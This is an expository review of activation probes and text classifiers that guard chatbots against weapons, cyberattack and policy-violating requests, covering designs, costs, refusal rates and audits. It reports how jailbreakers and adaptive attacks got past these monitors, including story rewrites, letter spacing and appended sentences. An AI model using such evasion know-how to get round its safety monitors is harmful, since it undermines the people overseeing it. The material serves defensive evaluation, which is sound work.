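An exponential moving average needs only the previous average, so the software doesn't have to store the last 16 scores. With α = 0.3 and a starting value of 0, the average peaks at 1.0 for text A, which passes, and reaches 1.77 at the fourth token for text B, so the verdicts are the same as before.

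A window of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or much longer ones. That length suits explanations of how to make a weapon, which take many words. But a single word can make a comment toxic, and averaging over 16 tokens could hide it. A platform would probably need a shorter window for comments and have to accept more false alarms from isolated words.

### Training the probe to wait

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge a response before it is complete. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph on the history of chemistry, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a harm probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two responses is labelled "harmful".

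Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to positions with high scores:

loss = Σₜ wₜ L(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

*L* is the cross-entropy loss, σ turns the averaged score into a probability, and τ controls how much more weight higher scores get. Anthropic sets τ to 1. For text B, the averages of 0.67, 2.67 and 3.33 get weights of 4%, 32% and 63%.

If text B is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 0.17 if all three positions counted equally, so the probe is penalised little for being unsure at the start. If text B is harmless, the loss is 3.06 instead of 2.39, so the weighting penalises a confident false alarm more heavily. This matches deployment, where one flag stops the whole response.

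Both changes helped in a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a chatbot. Attacks succeeded most often against probes trained with neither change and least often against probes trained with both. Probes that used activations from every layer also did better than those that used fewer layers, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against them. This result supports the idea behind SIREN, whose own comparison with single-layer probes also changed the type of classifier.

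### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score exceeds a fairly low threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

An attack that lowers the probe's score by 3 points but doesn't affect the text classifier lowers the combined score by only 1.65.

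Combining a probe with a text classifier helps most if the two make different mistakes. On the 7,000 exchanges, the probe alone did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

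The text classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low throughout a response evades both. Anthropic reduces this risk by passing on far more exchanges than it blocks. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%.

### Cost, refusals and paid attackers

The table compares Anthropic's four systems, with cost shown relative to the oldest. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

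| System | Cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small, then large text classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the original system raised computing costs by 23.7%. If the oldest system in the table adds about as much, the new one adds less than 1%.

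The effect on refusals is less impressive than the paper's main comparison suggests, which is between a rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original system. Anthropic's later version of that system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates include justified refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

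The security test was adaptive because participants attacked the system with the defence in place. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one serious vulnerability in the final system, but no attack got it to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Participants had no access to the probe's weights or the model's activations, so the result doesn't show how well the system would withstand a white-box attack.

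The tests also don't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The final system had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, but it also received the fewest queries. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the system with two text classifiers, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. These figures assume that each discovery is independent. Anthropic also changed the protected chatbot, some of the questions and the rewards between tests.

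A longer search can also find attacks that a shorter one missed. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that made the system with two text classifiers answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Long prompts that defeated Google's earlier probes

Google's probes check prompts sent to Gemini for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. They read activations from one layer in the middle of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training them mainly on short prompts and testing them on very different ones, such as conversations that turn malicious only after several messages. The longest prompts had a harmful request hidden before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in the long-prompt test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

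The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. If a malicious request has 100 tokens and the surrounding code has 900,000, the request accounts for about 0.01% of the scores being averaged.

An attention probe computes a weighted average instead:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

For each token *j*, a small network transforms the activations into a list yⱼ. The learned list *q* determines how much weight the token gets, and *v* determines how suspicious it looks. The full version adds several such scores. Even if each of the 100 malicious tokens had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they would make up only 10% of the total weight. This probe missed 88% of long attacks.

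Kramár and colleagues therefore tried MultiMax, which uses the highest token score instead of an average. Surrounding text can't lower a maximum, and MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But in a 900,000-token prompt, any one token can cause a false alarm, the same weakness as in the Qwen rule that flags a text if a single feature fires. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 scoring units instead of ten flagged 82%.

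The most successful design that Kramár and colleagues developed by hand combines averages and maxima. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t,

where αⱼ is the token's weight and vⱼ its score. The highest window average becomes the score for the prompt. One odd token is then less likely to cause a false alarm, and a short malicious passage can still stand out in a long prompt.

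| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

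AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a variant of MultiMax. The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, but this training took 22 times as much compute.

The exponential moving average did badly on harmless text here, although Anthropic relies on one. Google's version used one layer and was trained on plain averages, with each new token making up half of the moving average, whereas Anthropic's uses all layers and learns from smoothed scores. The result is a reason not to add a moving average to a probe that has already been trained, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's design fails.

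Few comments are close to this long, so these designs are less useful for toxicity detectors. On public datasets whose test texts resembled the training texts, ordinary attention probes did about as well as the designs from AlphaEvolve. Dilution could still matter when a platform checks long articles or whole discussion threads, or when a harasser surrounds an insult with pages of harmless text.

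### Probes and prompted models on the same attacks

A company can also detect misuse by instructing a language model to classify each prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models used in this way. They combined the error rates on nine test sets into a weighted average that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Weighted error | Attacks missed: known jailbreaks | Attacks missed: rewritten as stories |
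|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Attention within windows | 2.64% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

The paper claims that one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but in its published figures Flash and Pro outperform every probe trained only on short prompts. The paper also gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the reported totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the error would be 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe that uses windows, so the probe would be further behind.

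The probes are still attractive because they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted model. Google's combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to the language model, Flash. This system made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it made the fewest when Flash handled about 8% of prompts. These estimates are very uncertain, and Kramár and colleagues based the comparison on results from the test data, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

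Unlike Anthropic's system, Google's can block a prompt on the probe's score alone. In both systems, a low probe score ends the check, so the text-based stage can't catch an attack that the probe scores low.

### An early claim about resistance to attack

The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* claimed that probes resist adversarial attacks better than text classifiers do, however much access the attacker has. It also reported that the two kinds of detector make unrelated errors, an early argument for combining them.

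Later results support the second claim better than the first. Anthropic found a weaker correlation between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. But in Google's tests, the probe with windows missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed twice as many attacks rewritten as stories. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes an adaptive attack that got all 300 altered prompts past another probe.

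Google's own adaptive test was fairly mild. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once as a story, and a second check confirmed that the chatbot's answer was still harmful. An earlier version gave the attacking model feedback on whether each attempt had worked and let it try again, but this worked no better than the same number of fresh attempts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

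### Probes after the model changes

A probe's weights only make sense for the activations it was trained on. The invented two-number probe with weights (1.2, −0.8) flagged a text with activations (2, 0.5) because its score of 2.0 was above the threshold of 1.5. If fine-tuning swaps the roles of the two numbers, the same text produces (0.5, 2) and scores −1.0, so the probe no longer flags it even though the activations contain the same information.

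In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether linear probes still work after a model is updated. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Each probe was trained to detect one of four things: harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations or requests that a model should refuse. The probes read the activations of the prompt's last token, each at one of six layers.

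Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
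|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little damage to the probes, probably because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning often damaged them, and it made no difference whether the new matrices were separate or merged.

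Probes for personal data had large drops most often, in 57% of their tests, while probes for requests that should be refused had them in only 8%. Probes for harmful prompts, the kind closest to toxicity detection, had large drops in 36% of their tests. A third of those tests involved quantisation, which caused only 16 large drops across all four kinds of probe, so at least half of the harmful-prompt tests after fine-tuning must have shown a large drop.

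New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix *A* that maps the new activations, φ′(x), approximately back to the old ones. The unchanged probe then reads Aφ′(x). In the invented example, *A* would swap the two numbers back.

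In a smaller set of 216 tests, this method repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard for success was low, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70, but typical results were much better. For harmful prompts, the repaired probes reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Matrices fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, which suggests that the repair undoes the change in the activations.

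A repaired probe may still need a new operating threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but a platform with a fixed threshold gets more false alarms. Duan reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but a standard based on AUROC can't detect whether they do. Duan also didn't attack the repaired probes.

The experiments covered only two models and probes that read a single token, which David and colleagues found to be especially sensitive to typing errors. Probes that average over many tokens or layers might survive fine-tuning better. But all the updates kept the model's architecture. A new generation of chatbot may have different layers, in which case the company has to train a new probe. Anthropic did its detailed tests with a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, but the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a probe that reads Sonnet 4.5's activations.

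### Training with very few examples

Retraining is easy if the company has kept its labelled data, but there may be only a handful of examples of a new kind of abuse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positive examples to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers.

They trained probes either on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails or on the same spam with 1,750 ordinary emails. With the larger set, most of the probes gave the few spam emails extra weight. For the five best kinds of probe, the larger set raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the benefit nearly disappeared.

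Doubling the number of examples with synthetic spam emails, which GPT-4o mini wrote based on the real ones, helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples, possibly because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style.

This could be useful to moderators, who have plenty of harmless comments but may have seen only three examples of a new coded insult. But recognising spam is easy, and the tests left out emails that the language model itself had misjudged. Training on many ordinary emails slightly reduced the share of spam text messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate. A probe trained on three insults might likewise recognise close copies and miss the next variation. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test toxic or deliberately altered text.

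### Running a model only for its activations

A text classifier doesn't depend on the activations of the chatbot it protects, so a company that changes its chatbot can keep the old classifier. The company should test the classifier again, though, because the new chatbot may phrase harmful answers differently. Duan also notes that text-based guards are easier to reuse across models. Anthropic's text classifiers are fine-tuned versions of its small Haiku models, and they can protect larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

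McKenzie and colleagues report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes need about a million times less computation than language models used as monitors, and they attribute this to reusing activations that already exist. A platform that moderates human posts has no chatbot whose activations it could reuse, so to use a probe it would have to run a language model on every comment just to get the activations.

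Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 54 billion for a model with 27 billion parameters. That is nearly seven times as much computation as a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs, and about 250 times as much as a BERT detector needs. The probe adds almost nothing to this, but the platform has to run the model underneath. The platform could use a much smaller model, as SIREN's released software does, although a smaller model's activations may contain less useful information.

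A moderation platform that runs an open model only for its activations does gain control over updates. An AI company fine-tunes its chatbot for many reasons, and each round can damage the probe. The platform can leave its model unchanged for years, so its probe keeps working on the same kind of text. It would still have to retrain the probe when people invent new insults or ways to disguise them.

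## Testing what the detectors respond to

A probe can separate harmful from harmless texts almost perfectly without detecting harm itself. If the harmful examples in its training data are about malware and the harmless ones are about cooking, it can tell them apart by topic alone. Two audits from 2026 tested for such shortcuts by changing only the part of a text that should determine its classification.

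### Harmful and legitimate requests on one topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, a July paper submitted to the IEEE, the independent researcher Schwarz (2026) tested activation probes on 450 pairs of requests. Each pair contains a harmful request and a similarly worded legitimate one on the same topic. For example, one user might want to adapt a malicious program and release it, while another wants to analyse the program after an attack on their company.

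Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz checked and labelled each one. The requests are not public because some contain dangerous instructions, so outsiders can't judge how well the pairs match. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same requests separately, and its labels matched Schwarz's 94.2% of the time. But it rated the phrasing as comparable in only 72% of its comparisons, so some pairs probably differ in more than what the user wants.

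The probes were trained on much easier data. The harmful examples were 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones were 100 from Alpaca, a set of general instructions for training chatbots. Schwarz first tested the probes on 320 other AdvBench requests and 250 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless.

### A score from two averages

The main probe in the study is simpler than SIREN's network. For each request *x*, it takes the highest value that each activation in one layer reaches at any token, which gives a list z(x). It then averages these lists over the harmful and the harmless training requests and uses the difference between the two averages:

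v = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖ and s(x) = v · z(x).

Suppose the layer has two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

The probe flags a request if its score exceeds a threshold τ. Schwarz set τ at the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 harmful requests, so that the probe would catch about 95% of similar ones. This rule controls the miss rate but not the false-positive rate, which depends on how far below τ the harmless requests score.

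On the broad test data, they lay far below it, and the probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. Schwarz then applied the same probes and thresholds to the 70 pairs in the main test set:

| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 98.6% |
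| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The Llama probe flagged 139 of the 140 requests, so at this threshold it did little more than detect sensitive topics. Results were similar on the other 380 pairs, where the five probes flagged 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and 47% to 100% of the harmless ones.

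Length may account for some of the false alarms. The requests in the main test set have 20 to 38 words, which is longer than typical AdvBench and XSTest prompts, and taking a maximum over more tokens can raise an activation's value but cannot lower it. This could shift many scores past the old threshold. Length is less likely to explain the fall in AUROC on the pairs, because the harmful and harmless requests there have the same length limits.

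### Right order, no usable threshold

In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner. That sounds like a working detector, but a platform has to judge each request without its partner. Here are invented scores for four pairs:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Phishing | 7 | 6 |
| Stalking | 5 | 4 |
| Forged documents | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in all four pairs, but in only 10 of the 16 possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 0.625. A threshold of 2.5 catches all four harmful requests but also blocks three of the four harmless ones. A threshold of 8.5 blocks no harmless requests but catches only the malware request. No threshold brings the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate below 37.5%, because the topic affects the score more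 than the user's aim does.

Schwarz also tested whether better thresholds would solve the problem. For each probe, he chose a new threshold using four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. The average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores contain useful information, but a filter with these error rates would be hard to use on its own.

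### Other probes and a bag of words

Taking the difference between two averages is a crude way to train a probe, so Schwarz trained other classifiers on the same activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. He also trained two classifiers without activations, one on words and word pairs and one on short character sequences. Such classifiers are often called "bag-of-words" models because they largely ignore word order. They give more weight to terms that are rare in the rest of the data.

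| Classifier, trained on the broad data | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% |
| Words or characters only | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% |

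Schwarz correctly concludes that the alternative probes replace false alarms with misses, but logistic regression is clearly the better probe. At the transferred thresholds, its average error rate is 20% to 30%, compared with 37% to 50% for the difference of means. A platform that uses the probe only to select texts for further checks might accept its misses, whereas a probe that selects nearly everything on a topic saves little work.

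The two text-only classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad data, almost as high as those of the activation probes. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to separate AdvBench from XSTest, and a near-perfect score on such data is weak evidence that a probe recognises harm. On the pairs, the text-only classifiers fell almost to chance, while every activation probe stayed well above it. The activations seem to provide some information about what the user wants that a list of suspicious words doesn't.

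### Training on matched pairs

Schwarz then trained classifiers on the pairs themselves, using activations from three of the models and keeping both requests in each pair together in either the training or the test data. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error rate fell to between 4% and 11%. The classifiers also transferred to two of the other sets of pairs, with an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes could fit the original training data largely without using it.

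The word and character classifiers also improved to about 0.955 when trained on the pairs. The harmless requests must therefore contain telltale words, perhaps "audit" or "incident report". Some of the activation classifiers' success may depend on the same words, which someone with bad intentions could easily add.

A probe can also improve without training on the pairs. Schwarz trained one on 3,008 other requests from 43 categories, using a version of the mean difference that accounts for how the activations vary together, as the Mahalanobis distance does. With its threshold fixed in advance, the probe caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and flagged 16% to 26% of their partners. On the other sets, it caught 81% to 91% and flagged 5% to 14%.

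These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz picked the method after it had ranked the pairs well. The training data, the layer and the way of combining tokens all changed at once, so it is unclear which helped most. Still, the "wall" in the title seems to come at least partly from narrow training data and a crude score. Schwarz applies the term only to the three of five probes that met his criteria, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results.

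Developers can also include legitimate requests on dangerous topics in the training data. Schwarz mentions a recent probe for chemical misuse that was trained this way. His results apply less to such a probe, or to the probes deployed at Anthropic and Google, than to one trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

### Spaces and underscores between letters

Schwarz also altered the spelling of requests in 151 pairs by putting a space between all letters or an underscore after each one. He then compared the probe on Qwen 2.5 32B with the model's own ability to identify the more harmful request in each pair.

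| | Unaltered | Spaces | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the harmful request | 97.7% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.721 |
| Harmful requests flagged by the probe | 94.7% | 58.3% | 61.6% |

The disguise didn't confuse the model, but it made the probe miss more than a third of the harmful requests. This isn't strong evidence that a probe can be easier to fool than the model, because the probe processed only the first 64 tokens of each request. Every disguised request was longer than that, and the model received the full text. Adding spaces only to common words such as "the" hardly changed the AUROC.

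A normaliser like the one Górski and colleagues built could undo both disguises, and Schwarz doesn't present them as a practical way to evade a filter. The test also didn't include an attacker who could adapt the text to the probe.

### Deleting the rule

Moderators enforce written rules that differ between sites, so a comment allowed on one site may not be allowed on another. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (August 2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to the rule at all. Their main dataset, OmniCompliance, combines rules with descriptions of cases in 20 areas, including data protection law and the content policies of Reddit and X.

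Their activation score is also a difference of means, but it uses only the last token's activations and needs as few as ten labelled pairs. For most tests, they used Llama 3.2 1B. They removed a field that gave away the answer, such as a note that a company had paid a fine. Then they changed or deleted the rule, retrained the score for each version and measured its AUROC:

| Text given to the probe | AUROC |
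|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case without a rule | 0.955 |
| Case with another rule from the same area | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from a different area | 0.955 |
| Correct rule without the case | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no significant difference in any of the 20 areas. Four larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, gave nearly the same result, although the two Qwen models did slightly worse in two areas without the rule.

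This doesn't prove that the score would stay the same if the rule mattered. Many of the cases come from real enforcement actions, and their descriptions may make the wrongdoing obvious. If a company has hidden a data leak from its customers, a reader can guess that it broke a rule without knowing which one. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote cases in which nobody could guess the answer without knowing the rule.

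### Crossing two rules with two cases

Each group in the new test has two rules and two cases, which make four combinations. In one of the paper's examples, a bank may carry out simplified checks on a dormant account if the balance is below a limit. The bank has done so for an account with $2,500:

| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Allowed |
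| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Allowed | Violation |

Each rule appears once with a violation and once without, and so does each case. A detector that uses only the rule or only the case therefore gives the same verdict on a violation and a non-violation, so its accuracy is at most 50% and it never gets all four combinations right. Random guessing would get all four right in 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of groups.

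The test has 200 such groups, and a program calculates the correct verdicts from the numbers.

| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Activation score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
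| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard fail by construction. They look for fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they have no basis for changing their verdict when the rule changes. Their failure shows that they are the wrong tool for this task, but not that they misread rules. (The paper reports that one of them got one group completely right, which should be impossible if the rule was really absent.)

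The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where the same model with the same rule and case performed at chance when it had to answer at once, but solved about three quarters of the groups when it could write out its reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues ran the version with written reasoning on only 40 groups, and its 95% confidence interval is 59% to 85%, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

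The test may still be harder than ordinary moderation. A detector has to find the type of account, look up the matching limit and compare two numbers, whereas an ordinary rule such as "No slurs, even in quotation marks" requires no arithmetic. In an earlier version of the test, one rule permitted what the other prohibited, and Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge, reached an AUROC of 0.710. A detector could do well in that version just by recognising whether a rule sounded strict, but the activation score and both fixed-category guards still performed at chance.

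### A guard that finds the right rule

Latent Policy Guard, a model with 4 billion parameters, accepts custom rules. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations from the crossed test, each with a list of the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. The guard flagged 182 of them, and its output identified the right rule with 91% to 95% accuracy across three versions of the list.

They then replaced the violated rule in the list with its counterpart, which allowed exactly what had happened. All 182 verdicts should have changed to "safe", but only 7.1% did. When they instead deleted only the violated rule, 44.5% changed.

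The second figure doesn't quite fit the paper's description of the guard's verdicts as nearly independent of the rule. The guard apparently responds to whether the list contains a rule on the subject, and much less to what that rule permits. This error would confuse a moderator, because the guard would cite the correct rule for a verdict that contradicts it.

### Negative tone and telltale vocabulary

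If the score doesn't depend on the rule, it may depend on something as simple as tone. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction to positive and negative film reviews and used it, unchanged, to detect rule violations in OmniCompliance. This direction reached an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.952 for the activation score trained for the task. They had set a target in advance for the activation score to significantly beat the best of several simple methods in at least 12 of the 20 areas, and it did so in 11.

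If a researcher tries a random direction in all 17 layers and keeps the layer where it works best on validation data, it has an average AUROC of 0.714 on the test data. The fair baseline is therefore 0.71 rather than 0.5, though an AUROC of 0.95 is still much better.

Some benchmarks can't show whether a detector understands rules, because a model can predict the labels from vocabulary alone. The audit found this problem in four of seven compliance benchmarks. On DynaBench, a bag-of-words model that never received the rule reached an AUROC of 0.982. On SafePyramid, one that received only the rule, not the conversation, reached at least 0.90. AIReg-Bench has expert labels, but its documents differed in style, and a bag-of-words model still scored 0.957.

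These shortcuts are often specific to one dataset. When the team trained the bag-of-words model on DynaBench's separate training data instead of on part of the test data, its F1 on the test data was only 0.51 to 0.61.

The audit found the same weakness in two of the seven safety benchmarks that Jiao and colleagues used to compare SIREN with guard models. A bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.903 on ToxicChat and 0.895 on SafeRLHF. Its macro F1 averaged 74.6 across all seven benchmarks, above SIREN's 72.3 but below the 84.4 of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Jiao and colleagues had reported at least 85.6 for every version of SIREN in their main comparison.

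The audit doesn't explain this gap. In its tests, SIREN also flagged 41% of ordinary instructions, which suggests a problem with the threshold or the set-up. The lower figure therefore needs confirmation, but it is still a reason not to rely on the original results alone.

### Moving to unfamiliar data

Sadhu and colleagues tested the activation score on unfamiliar texts by training it on ten of eleven datasets and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a bag-of-words model trained in the same way.

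Although the averages are equal, the two methods' scores differ widely on individual datasets. On OmniCompliance, the activations scored 0.783 and the bag of words 0.523, but on a dataset of legal questions, the activations scored 0.549 and the bag of words 0.865. On the seven safety datasets, which are closest to toxicity detection, the averages were 0.718 for the activations and 0.693 for the bag of words. Reading the activations may therefore help a little on unfamiliar harmful text, but far less than results on familiar data suggest.

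The score needed training on a related kind of data. When trained only on the compliance datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.552 on the safety ones. When trained only on the safety datasets, it averaged 0.476 on the compliance ones. That second average includes a good result on OmniCompliance (0.784) and results of about 0.3 on financial and legal questions, where the score ranked most pairs of texts the wrong way round and so did worse than flagging texts at random.

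Even between areas of OmniCompliance, the threshold transferred less well than the ranking, which is a milder form of what Schwarz found. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943 when the score came from a different area. But a threshold that gave 5% false positives in one area gave more than 26% in the worst 5% of transfers.

### Changes to the text and to the answer

Rewording had little effect on the activation score, which kept 99.4% of its performance on paraphrased cases and lost less than the bag of words did in 18 of the 20 areas. Position affected it much more. Its AUROC fell to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case, and adding one sentence to the end of a case reversed 72.4% of its correct "violation" verdicts, compared with 3.4% for the bag of words.

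This fits what David and colleagues found about typing errors and probes that use only the last token. Averaging over all tokens would probably help, but in these tests it also lowered the AUROC by 0.099.

The team also used the score to choose the best of five responses from a language model. In a test of precise instructions, such as the required format of an answer, the chosen responses followed every instruction 5.2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones. An adaptive attack by someone with full access to the model removed this benefit completely.

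### Quotations and reclaimed slurs

Neither audit used its paired tests on toxic comments, but moderators often face similar pairs. One person attacks someone with a slur, and another repeats the slur to report the attack. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes reports like the second as a known source of false alarms and gives the example of a moderator who writes that they deleted a comment calling some group "dumb".

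Suppose 600 comments use a slur as an attack and 400 quote one to complain about it. If Schwarz's error rates for Qwen 2.5 32B applied here, the difference-of-means probe would flag 566 of the attacks and 274 of the complaints. Logistic regression on the same activations would flag 257 attacks and 12 complaints. The real rates for slurs could be very different, but a test set with only insults and small talk would not reveal the first probe's false alarms on complaints or the second's missed attacks.

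Quoted text affects toxicity scores more on some sites than on others. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity scores of replies that opposed hate speech, then removed quoted passages and replaced common slurs with "person". The scores hardly changed, so quotations were probably too rare in those discussions to explain why the replies scored as toxic.

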